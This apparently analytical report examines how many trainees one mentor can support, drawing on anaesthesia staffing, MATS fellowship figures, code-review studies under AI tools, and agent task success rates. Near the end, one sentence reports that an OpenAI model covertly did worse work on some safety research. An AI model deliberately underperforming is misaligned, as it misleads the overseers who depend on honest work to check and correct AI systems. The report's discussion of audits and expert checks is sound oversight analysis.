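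Almost all the shortages came at the start of the day, when many patients needed anaesthesia at once. Each first case needed the anaesthesiologist for about 22 minutes. When Epstein and Dexter excluded the period up to eight o'clock, the share of days with a shortage at three rooms per anaesthesiologist fell from 99% to 14%. The share was 62% if the hospital also had to cover lunch and other breaks. A hospital could avoid many of these shortages by staggering its first operations or bringing in extra anaesthesiologists early in the morning.

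The same thing can happen to a mentor. Suppose each of *k* trainees needs the mentor for a fixed share *m* of the time, at random moments. When one trainee needs the mentor, the chance that at least one other does too is 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

| Trainees per mentor | Mentor's time used at 15% each | Chance of a clash at 15% each | Mentor's time used at 5% each | Chance of a clash at 5% each |
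|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 28% | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 60% | 39% | 20% | 14% |
| 6 | 90% | 56% | 30% | 23% |

Two trainees at 15% and six at 5% take up the same share of the mentor's time, but with six, it happens more often that at least two need the mentor at once. Such clashes would be more common than this if everyone joined on the same day or had the same deadline. They would do less harm than in an operating theatre, because a question about an experiment can usually wait until the afternoon. But a trainee who waits a week may lose that week or spend it on the wrong experiment.

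### Why the ratios differ so much

The figures of six people per group leader, two rooms per anaesthesiologist and two new pilots for every three experienced ones seem very different, partly because of who is counted. The six people in a UK biology group include technicians, as well as postdocs who may give more help than they need, while the Air Force's figure includes only new pilots. Xing and colleagues compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest, so their results can show that crowding may be harmful, but not at what point the harm begins.

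The groups also need very different amounts of the expert's time. A new pilot needs a flight lead for the whole flight, while a biology student may see the group leader for an hour or two a week. A software team or research lab can't safely copy these ratios, or the ones AI safety fellowships use, without knowing how much help its own newcomers need.

The number of trainees one mentor can handle also grows as the trainees learn. A senior expert who spends 30% of their time on mentoring can take two newcomers who each need 15%. Once those two need only 5% each, the expert can take a third newcomer, and once the third also needs only 5%, a fourth. Starting with all four at once would take 60% of the expert's time.

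## How many fellows does one mentor carry in AI safety programmes?

MATS, one of the largest AI safety fellowships, had four fellows for every mentor in summer 2023 and planned for 1.2 in summer 2026. More researchers now want to mentor than MATS has room for, and several mentors often share a fellow, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that mentors can handle fewer people than before. Meetings usually take an hour or two a week per fellow, and a few mentors have supervised eight or nine people at once. Mentors say they do less of their own research as a result, but nobody seems to have measured how much less.

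### How a fellowship works

A MATS fellow does full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. Mentors come from AI companies, research non-profits, universities and government. MATS pays for housing, offices and computing and arranges a stipend, so mentors need to provide little except supervision.

MATS applicants first choose a broad research area and then apply to "streams" within it, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. The mentors decide whom to accept. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The previous summer, one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met their standard.

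Fellows meet their mentor at least once a week. They usually submit a research plan halfway through the programme and present their results at the end. They can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS grants to more than 80% of those who apply.

### Why there are fewer fellows per mentor

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
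| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The first row comes from MATS's *Winter 2023*, and the last two come from its *Summer 2025* and the MATS page for summer 2026. MATS has given the number of mentors for winter 2023–24 as both 20 and 23, and using 23 would make the ratio 2.7. The latest cohort finished on 4 December 2026, but MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives no totals for it.

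The simplest reason for the fall is that many people want to mentor. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, about 2.6 each, when it expected to accept only 80. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and MATS chose about half.

MATS also prefers to spread its fellows across more mentors, because it wants to support many research agendas in case some fail, and because it thinks a new mentor's first fellow can be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. In winter 2023–24 it was also short of money, and most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for, so even the higher ratios of that period were below what many mentors were willing to take on.

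Shared supervision lowers the number of fellows per mentor without lowering anyone's workload. In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, each project has a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions, and some also have co-mentors, who come to meetings as needed. MATS counts both as mentors. If every fellow in summer 2026 had two mentors, the 100 mentors would each supervise an average of 2.4 fellows.

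MATS also divides its fellows unevenly among mentors, so the cohort average does not always show how many fellows share the typical fellow's mentor. If one mentor has four fellows and two others have one each, the average is two per mentor, but four of the six fellows share their mentor with three others. In winter 2024–25, when the average was also two, the median fellow's mentor had three fellows. (MATS counted co-mentors as one mentor for this figure, which raises it a little.) In summer 2024, the median fellow's mentor had only two.

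Senior people's time still seems limited. MATS asks advisers to rate would-be mentors out of ten. It generally accepted those rated seven or higher, plus some rated between five and seven who added variety. Some of the chosen mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS tried to make up the difference with other mentors but ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80. This suggests that far fewer people met its standard than wanted to mentor, although late replacements may also have been hard to find.

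Not every mentor is a senior expert. In winter 2023–24, 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS, and some used the programme to learn how to supervise. One expected to take two or three interns the following summer, but without that practice might have felt confident taking only one or two. Having a hundred mentors is a good sign for a field that needs more teachers, but some of them may not be able to do the field's hardest work unaided.

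In 2023, MATS called mentor time its main constraint. Its 2026 job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, instead lists funding, offices, housing and the capacity of its research managers as constraints. MATS now takes about 300 fellows a year.

### An hour or two a week

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Many streams in 2026 offered exactly that. Mentors at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, often gave two or three hours a week. One biosecurity mentor planned two half-hour meetings a week and warned that he would not debug code.

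Fellows' own reports are a little higher. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow said their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and the average was three. Two hours is 5% of a forty-hour week, about the same as the estimate for a UK biology group leader and a third of the 15% in the earlier worked example.

The hours a fellow receives can differ from the hours mentors spend on that fellow. A one-hour meeting with three fellows gives each of them an hour but takes only 20 minutes of the mentor's time per fellow. With two co-mentors, an hour for one fellow may take two hours of expert time. One mentor, however, switched from group to individual meetings after fellows complained about the group format through a member of MATS's staff.

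Besides meeting their fellows, mentors choose them, read drafts, answer messages and write references. Selection used to be especially slow. In winter 2023–24, MATS could afford programming tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor scored applicants in a spreadsheet to avoid favouring friends and found that this took a lot of time for little benefit.

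By summer 2026, MATS was doing much more of this centrally. According to an analysis of MATS admissions, about 2,200 people applied. A language model filtered out the clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the rest, and about 600 reached the stage where mentors ranked them. This presumably saved mentors many hours, though several mentors could still read the same person's application, because each of the 600 could apply to several streams.

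The same analysis includes a survey of former fellows from 2025, in which 21 respondents said a reference from their mentor had helped them and 32 mentioned better research or technical skills. A reference takes perhaps an hour to write, but the mentor can't easily delegate it because only someone who knows the fellow's work can write a useful one.

Suppose a mentor spends ten hours on selection, four hours on each fellow's drafts and two hours a week on each fellow for 12 weeks. The selection and draft figures are guesses. One fellow takes 38 hours and three take 94, or about 31 each. Selection takes about as long however many fellows the mentor accepts, so spreading fellows across more mentors uses more expert time in total.

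The extension can double the time a mentor spends in meetings. In 2024, mentors met their fellows less often during the extension than in the main programme, but even one hour a week for six months adds 26 hours, slightly more than the 24 hours of meetings in a 12-week programme.

All this is still much less than the three to ten weeks of colleagues' time that employers reported for an ordinary hire. Some of the difference arises because employers counted everyone who helped, while these hours leave out MATS's staff and the other fellows. Mentors have also picked people who can work alone for most of the week. A lab that hired the same people permanently would also have to teach them its systems, and would probably want to accept more than the top few applicants.

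### What research managers add

Research managers support fellows' planning and progress. Their role developed from Scholar Support, a coaching team that MATS introduced in winter 2022–23. Scholar Support coaches did not usually talk to the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches.

In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up and whether they had any feedback for Perez. Perez then got a summary, which he said provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS extended the arrangement to most of the next cohort.

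After that cohort, MATS asked fellows and mentors to estimate how much research management had changed the amount they accomplished, and how many productive hours it had given them over the ten weeks:

| | Median extra accomplished | Average extra accomplished | Median hours gained | Average hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 10% | 14% | 10 | 21 |
| Mentors | 10% | 12% | 4 | 8.9 |

These data are weak. The published totals imply that only about 15 mentors answered. They had to guess how the programme would have gone without research managers, and the organisation that asked them employed those managers. MATS had no comparison group.

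The mentors' two answers seem inconsistent, since four hours is 1% of ten full working weeks, not 10%. The mentors may have been thinking only of their MATS work when they gave the percentage. A mentor who spent two hours a week with each of three fellows would spend 60 hours with them over the ten weeks, and four hours is about 7% of that. Or the mentors may have meant that the work went better, not that they had more time for it.

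Another survey answer helps to explain why the saving was so small. MATS asked mentors whether they would have given fellows the extra time themselves without a research manager, and 57% said "probably not". Research managers therefore seem to have done much work that nobody would otherwise have done, which helps fellows but doesn't save experts much time. The saving could be larger where fellows would otherwise have brought these problems to their mentors, as often happens in an ordinary team.

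Research managers can also catch problems early. Mentors help decide which fellows continue, so a fellow may not want to tell them that a project has stalled. One mentor said the weekly reports revealed small problems and dissatisfaction that would otherwise have emerged much later, or not at all.

Research management takes some skill, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager thought theirs could use more research experience. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists two to five years' experience in research, management or mentoring, and a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. In the 2024 survey, fellows and mentors together valued the service at about $184,000 for the cohort, which would pay four or five such managers for three months. The service therefore seems worth the money, though people may not reliably price something they got for free. Research managers are also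 probably quicker to find than senior researchers, because they don't need to be able to judge the most difficult research.

### Mentors with many fellows

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, said in a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that he was supervising nine fellows at once. He did this in his spare time, often in the evening, and spent about two hours a week on each project. He called mentoring time-efficient and said he didn't know why more people don't do it, though he suggested that being as extroverted as he is might help.

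He also described how Evan Hubinger, the programme's first mentor, took on seven people and set aside his Fridays for them. Nanda later had about eight fellows at a time. They work in pairs, and each pair writes a paper and gets an hour and a half with him every week.

| Mentor | Fellows at once | Weekly time | Time per fellow | Mentor load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, by Nanda's account | 7 | 8 hours (one day) | 69 minutes | 3% |
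| Nanda, more recently | 8 | 6 hours of meetings | 45 minutes | 2% |

Nanda can keep the load this low partly because of how he selects fellows. MATS (2025) announced that about 32 people would enter his five-week online training for summer 2026 and about eight would go on to the research phase. To apply for an earlier round, candidates had to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and write up what they found. The training ends with a two-week project in pairs, and he chooses who continues mainly on the results, so he has seen every fellow do research before the weekly meetings start.

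His six hours of meetings a week don't include the work of running this process, so his full load is well above that for part of the year. The online phase has included talks and live research sessions, and in summer 2025 he also helped eight to ten people who had not reached the research phase write papers.

Nanda says all his recent fellows have published at a leading machine learning conference, and in summer 2025 five of the eight had little previous experience in his field. But people who pass such a demanding selection might do well under any competent mentor. It would be risky to give one researcher eight ordinary new hires just because Nanda can manage eight fellows.

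He also explains more generally that so little time can be enough because research taste takes years to learn but very little time to use. An expert can tell someone in a few minutes that an experiment won't settle the question, and save them weeks. On this view, a mentor can guide many people at once, as long as those people can do the daily work alone. Arthur Conmy, another mentor, says on the MATS summer 2026 page that he finds it easier to steer projects than to teach someone from scratch to carry them out quickly.

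A growing field needs people who can eventually judge research for themselves instead of relying on a mentor's judgment. Fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their own research taste 1.35 points higher after the programme, on a ten-point scale where eight meant they could usually find and pursue good directions independently. Mentors rated the average fellow 7.2 halfway through. These ratings are encouraging for a ten-week programme, but neither tested what the fellows could do without a mentor.

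Some former fellows have become mentors fairly quickly. Conmy was one of Nanda's nine fellows in 2023 and had his own stream by summer 2026. Marius Hobbhahn was a fellow in winter 2022–23, founded the research organisation Apollo Research and was helping MATS choose mentors two years later. These are probably among the fastest cases, and Conmy had published several papers before he worked with Nanda.

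### Other ways to divide the supervision

The Anthropic stream starts with a session where researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week before they state their preferences, and MATS assigns projects in the second week. On some projects, the fellows meet every day without their mentors. This lets them solve small problems together and save the weekly mentor meeting for decisions that need an expert.

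Others add a tier between mentor and fellow, as biology labs do with postdocs. One mentor in autumn 2026 planned to have a postdoc or PhD student from his group give each fellow feedback about once a week. At the Alignment Research Center, a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time working with or learning from researchers other than their mentor.

Among other fellowships, LASR Labs in London puts participants in small teams with a shared supervisor, while SPAR is part-time and mostly remote. MATS also runs a residency for up to 30 people a year, with individual plans and a system for residents to keep one another accountable.

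Programmes may also compete for the same mentors. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, ran its Astra Fellowship at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, and some MATS mentors said they would have mentored for another programme if not for MATS. Anthropic has its own fellowship as well as its stream at MATS. Adding up every programme's mentors would therefore overstate the number in the field.

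### Do mentors lose research time?

In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said time spent on one more fellow would come out of their own projects, and 20% said it would come out of time for their other fellows. These answers are about taking on one extra fellow, so they don't show that mentoring reduced anyone's output overall.

Mentors can get some of that time back if the fellows advance their research. One mentor credited MATS with a project that would not otherwise have happened, and another with a line of work on steering a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. A third had hired a former fellow. But far fewer mentors than expected said the programme had advanced their own agenda, and MATS thinks first-time mentors had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks.

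The more reliable benefit to mentors seems to be practice. Mentors estimated that the programme had made them 18% better at mentoring, though it is unclear exactly what that figure means. One thought the programme had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. Nanda believes that mentoring prepared him to lead a team. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he has much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better, and that many researchers supervise "very grudgingly".

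He is unusually keen, and everyone in these surveys had volunteered. In a sudden expansion, managers might have to ask reluctant researchers to mentor too. Those researchers could lose more research time per newcomer and teach less well, but surveys of volunteers can't show by how much.

### When the mentor has little time

In winter 2023–24, fellows rated the mentoring 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the rest chose the other fellows.

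A few fellows had a harder time. One worked remotely and, in the last two or three weeks, met their mentor only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes. The fellow mostly used these meetings to give updates, got almost no help from the mentor between them, and relied on other people. Another fellow's mentor knew the project only in outline. This fellow enjoyed the freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved, and got enough help from another fellow and a research manager to finish.

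A fellow with a busy mentor can cope if somebody else nearby knows enough to help. That person may not need to be very senior. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that someone who joined his team in the last six months can often mentor a beginner well and is more likely to have time.

The survey results don't show how often a lack of mentor time harms the research. Mentors thought that 77% of their fellows could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but MATS did not break this down by how many fellows each mentor had or how many hours each mentor gave. The programmes have also kept groups small enough that few fellows have shared a mentor with ten others. Nanda's stream comes closest to that size, and he chooses people who need very little of his time.

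## Does AI reduce the load on senior people or add to what they must review?

AI tools now answer some of the questions that people used to ask colleagues, and they do the first check on a lot of new code. They also help people write much more code. At one software company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled in about a year, and nearly a third of them ended up with no human review. Reviewers there and in AI developers' public projects seem to comment about as much as before, but on far more code. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has reduced the total time a senior expert spends on each newcomer.

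The time a team spends on review depends on how many changes people submit, what share of them humans review, and how long each review takes. AI increases the number of changes, so total review time can stay the same only if humans review a smaller share of them or spend less time on each one.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could improve its systems instead. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts increased to make up for the drop. The company attributes these changes to its coding agents, AI programs that can carry out multi-step tasks and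 seem to be good at finding faults in its research infrastructure.

OpenAI sells such agents, and it didn't count the hours its experts saved. Better infrastructure would also have led to fewer questions. But the explanation is believable, and it fits Houck and colleagues' report that newcomers who used FirstMate, the AI onboarding assistant, got started faster.

Most of these questions probably didn't need a senior expert. AI seems to fill the role of a helpful colleague who joined six months ago, which is useful to a fast-growing team with few such colleagues. If AI answered enough questions to cut the mentor load from 15% to 10%, the 20 seniors in the earlier example could train 60 newcomers at once instead of 40. The size of that cut is a guess because no study has measured it.

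AI is less likely to help with knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, an agent that read only the code might try to fix the deliberate "bug" at IBM.

Newcomers may also learn less when AI does the explaining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers had to learn a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Learning a job involves much more than learning one library, so the result may not carry over. If it does, newcomers with AI could start contributing sooner and still take longer to become mentors. In the earlier example, such a delay greatly slowed the team's growth.

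### Twice as many pull requests per reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer each month. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

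The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
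| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Hiring doesn't explain the doubling. If each developer submitted about twice as many pull requests and the total tripled, the number of developers must have grown by roughly half, about as fast as the number of reviewers.

Reviewing per person less than doubled, though, because humans reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The number with a human review rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89), or 1.6 times per reviewer. Per reviewer, the number with a written comment rose to only 1.1 times its earlier level. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without writing anything.

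A few people reviewed far more than the median. The study doesn't report whether they were the company's senior experts. If they were, the load on those experts may have grown by much more than these figures show.

The remaining human review was no quicker. After the company set its target, pull requests it labelled AI-authored got 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size that the same person submitted in the same month. They also took 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review had taken at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by having more work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began letting AI approve some pull requests automatically.

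Adopting AI also raised the number of pull requests senior engineers submitted by about 42%, compared with 27% for the most junior grade, though the difference could be chance. These estimates may be too high, since one stricter method reduced the figure for all developers from 42% to 14%. Even so, seniors seem to have produced more despite the extra reviewing.

### Was the missing review needed?

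The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after making an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after making other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than just doing more repairs.

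Some human review may never have accomplished much. Even before the push to use AI, about half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but others probably glanced at it and approved it. An AI reviewer could easily catch as many bugs as a person who only glances at the code.

However, reverts mostly reflect mistakes that somebody notices quickly. They miss code that works today but is hard to change next year, and He and colleagues say their measures also miss many defects and incidents. AI-authored pull requests became the large majority only in the last few months of the study, so slower problems had little time to appear. Developers may also have skipped human review mainly for the safest changes. In that case, the steady revert rate suggests that a company can skip human review of its easiest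 changes, but not of the rest.

Review also teaches, and the online retailer's newcomers kept some of the benefit of the extra feedback after it ended. If a company stops commenting on newcomers' work, it may take years to notice what they failed to learn. The study by He and colleagues did not look separately at newcomers, so it can't settle this.

The safest conclusion is that the company could skip some human review for a few months without an obvious increase in broken code. That is still useful to a team in a hurry, as long as it keeps reviewing newcomers' work.

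### The same pattern at AI developers

Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in 2,135 public code repositories, most belonging to prominent AI developers. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use in both periods. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the share reviewed by humans was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally, so a small number of prolific AI users may account for it.

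For 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests, the share that humans reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout.

Even where humans kept reviewing, they wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying these figures gives 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments per contributor as before. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different groups, but it matches what He and colleagues found at the company they studied, where the median reviewer's written reviews also stayed flat.

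Careful reviewers might leave fewer comments per line because AI tends to write long-winded code and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the small mistakes. But reviewers are unlikely to understand nearly three times as much code as well as before without asking more questions about it.

### Do core developers write less because they review more?

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, argue that reviewing other people's AI-assisted code leaves experienced developers less time for their own. They studied GitHub Copilot, an early AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. When it launched as a limited preview in June 2021, it supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. Xu and colleagues could therefore make a difference-in-differences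 comparison like the one at the retailer. Among 1,699 contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects, they compared those who worked in supported languages with those who didn't, over the year before the launch and the year after.

Microsoft's projects were a sensible choice because its employees were among the few people with early access to Copilot, but the data don't show who actually used it.

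Xu and colleagues defined core developers as the quarter of contributors who had made the most commits before the launch. (A commit is a saved change, and one pull request often contains several.) After the launch, core developers in supported languages reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits than expected from the comparison group. The increase in reviewing could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% fall to a 14% rise. There is clearer evidence that they reviewed code in about 5% more projects.

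The extra reviewing is much too small to explain the drop in commits. Before the launch, the average core developer made 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. Xu and colleagues estimate that the developer then did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year, so each extra review would have had to take as long as about 16 commits. If a developer programs for 20 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, each commit takes about 57 minutes, and 16 of them take more than 15 hours. Hardly any review takes that long. Even with 24 extra reviews, the top of the confidence interval, each would have to take more than six hours.

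Reviews may have become harder as well as more numerous, but the added difficulty is probably too small to matter. Pull requests in supported languages needed only 2.4% more follow-up commits before projects accepted them.

Core developers may have started to save their work in fewer, larger commits, which seems natural with a tool that fills in whole blocks of code. According to the study's discussion, they submitted nine fewer pull requests a year, but its separate estimate for this group is a rise of about 7%, which could be chance. If they submitted as many pull requests as before, the drop in commits doesn't show that they wrote less.

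The way the study picked core developers could also produce a drop, because someone who made an exceptional number of commits in one year will often make fewer in the next, whatever tools they use. The quarter of contributors with the fewest commits made 43.5% more after the launch, the next quarter made 12% more, the third made 4% fewer and the top quarter made 19% fewer. The same pattern would appear if everyone were returning to their usual level. Comparing core developers only with other core developers would largely solve the problem, but the study's main equation doesn't allow for a general decline among core developers, and it is unclear whether the calculation behind the 19% does.

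The study is therefore modest evidence that AI increased experienced developers' review work, and weak evidence that this extra work reduced their own output by a fifth. Copilot in 2021 was also far less capable than the tools at He and colleagues' company, where senior engineers submitted more pull requests after they adopted AI.

### When a newcomer's code comes from AI

A mentor could once judge how much a newcomer understood by reading their code. This works less well now that AI can produce neat code and a fluent description of it for someone who understands neither.

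In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers about pull requests written largely by AI. Most had reviewed at least ten. 78% said the number they had to review had increased since such pull requests became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem, and another third called them a minor one. One respondent complained of work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

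People who are annoyed about AI may have been more likely to respond, and the researchers found many respondents through open-source projects, where any stranger can submit code. A firm chooses its newcomers and can tell them what it expects, but its reviewers also have difficulty telling what the author understands. When code is described as reorganising a program without changing what it does, and it passes the automatic tests, 52% of respondents would probably accept it without further explanation if a human wrote it, but only 20% would if an AI did.

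Of the 195 reviewers who gave a usable answer about how they communicate, 54 said they had become blunter or mentored less when the code came from AI. A few had stopped writing long explanations for what looked like unedited AI output. One still helps genuine newcomers, but first asks them to show that they understand the change. This seems sensible for a busy mentor, although checking also takes time. Only 18 of 200 respondents mentioned using AI to do a first review or help sort the queue.

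*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that newcomers' accepted pull requests got far fewer reviews when they wrote the code with an AI agent. The newcomers were people who had not contributed code to the open-source project before. Their pull requests got an average of 5.5 reviews when written without an agent, slightly more than those of established contributors, and 0.15 when written with one. In 87% of the AI-assisted cases, nobody except the author and automated tools commented on the code before the project accepted it.

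Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easy tasks, which need less discussion. The projects accepted the newcomers' AI-assisted pull requests in about four hours on average, so some of these "newcomers" may also have been new employees or trusted partners who could approve their own work. The figures show that AI can let people contribute to a project while getting almost none of the feedback that helped the retailer's newcomers improve, but they don't prove that mentors are neglecting anyone.

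### Handing research tasks to agents

AI agents now do some of the work that a research team might give to a newcomer. OpenAI estimated in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

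Whether this saves an expert any time depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task would take an expert three hours, and the expert checks every attempt and redoes the failures from scratch. Handing the task to an agent then saves time if the check takes less than three hours multiplied by the success rate:

| Kind of task | Success rate | Longest check that still saves time |
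|---|---|---|
| All two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Watching over training | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Complex inference code | 25% | 45 minutes |

An expert should often need only a few minutes to check whether an agent has spotted a problem in a training run, but forty-five minutes is much tighter for making sure that three hours' worth of difficult code is correct. The calculation is too harsh because it ignores anything useful that a failed attempt may contain, but it also leaves out the time an expert can lose later by missing a mistake, which can be far more than three hours.

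Longer tasks need more supervision. OpenAI found that someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If supervising each agent-day took 15% of a researcher's day, the same share as mentoring a newcomer at a 15% load, the average researcher would spend nearly half the week supervising agents.

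The true figure may be much lower, partly because researchers no longer check everything. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly ask researchers to explain important work without help from AI, and that a failed audit delay any release that depends on the work. These audits would take more expert time, because the auditors would have to understand the research well enough to ask good questions.

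Research results are also harder to check than most software. Bad code often breaks something and gets reverted, but a badly designed experiment can run without errors and still give the wrong answer, so a research team can't rely on reverts to detect that it has cut review too far. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research, which makes expert checks harder for alignment teams to give up.

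People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is only a tiny part of what its agents write. So the agents have taken over little of the work that depends most on research taste.

Teaching an agent has one advantage over teaching a person. One respondent in Rahman and colleagues' survey adds important review corrections to the AI's instruction file so the agent can use them in every later task, while a mentor may have to explain the same thing to each newcomer separately. But some newcomers will eventually be able to supervise others, and no one has yet shown that an agent with a longer instruction file can do that.

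## Are senior alignment researchers the limiting resource in a surge?

Senior researchers' time is probably the limiting resource for small research organisations that have money and more good applicants than they can supervise. It is less likely to be the limit inside a large AI company, which can move experienced engineers onto safety work. Nearly all the evidence comes from asking people what they are short of. Nobody seems to have compared what an alignment team gains from more senior time with what it gains from more juniors, money or computing power.

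### A claim that researchers could test

Senior time is the limiting resource if adding more of it would help a team's research more than adding juniors, money or compute of about the same value. Comparing one senior hour with one full-time junior would be unfair because the junior costs far more.

Suppose a team's four seniors each keep 12 hours a week for mentoring, 48 hours in total, and each junior needs six hours, a mentor load of 15%. The team can then support eight juniors. If it has six, senior time is not the limit, because a seventh would add a full junior's work and extra mentoring time would add nothing. If it has eight, senior time is the limit, because a ninth would take help away from the others unless the seniors added six more hours a week.

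It also matters whether the claim is about one employer or the whole field. An organisation with money can hire senior researchers away from another, but this doesn't increase the field's total. If every organisation expanded at once, the extra senior researchers would have to come from outside the field.

### Why employers hire so selectively

Employers who had money but too few supervisors told MATS in late 2025 that they could hire only people who need very little supervision. These are usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute straight away. A weak hire takes up time that the seniors don't have, so employers trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

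Juniors need supervised work to become independent, but the employers who could offer it want people who are already independent. Hiring this way prolongs the shortage. Fellowships provide some supervised work, but three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work alone or just does well under close supervision.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar problem. Hiring managers at organisations with fewer than 50 people told BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, that they most wanted people who could lead work on their own and "hit the ground running". They didn't insist on years in AI safety and would take someone with an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere, so they may be short of experienced people in general rather than alignment experts.

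The spring 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which also found senior researchers scarce, puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. If 2,000 of them found research jobs, each needed 15% of a senior's time, and seniors spent 30% of their time mentoring, the field would need 1,000 seniors. If each needed only 5%, which is roughly what MATS fellows reported, it would still need about 330. *There should be more AI safety orgs* guessed that the whole field, including juniors, had 100 to 500 people. The field has grown since then, but the latest good count the reviewer could find dates from 2023. Fewer than 2,000 people may need supervision, because some do more than one fellowship and others go back to their old jobs.

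Apart from its section on grantmaking, the review relies heavily on material from MATS and Ryan Kidd, so it adds little independent evidence. MATS is a mentoring programme and ends its account of the interviews by asking for donations, so it benefits if people think mentoring is scarce. But it also supplies the field with junior researchers, and it had little to gain from reporting that employers struggle to absorb them.

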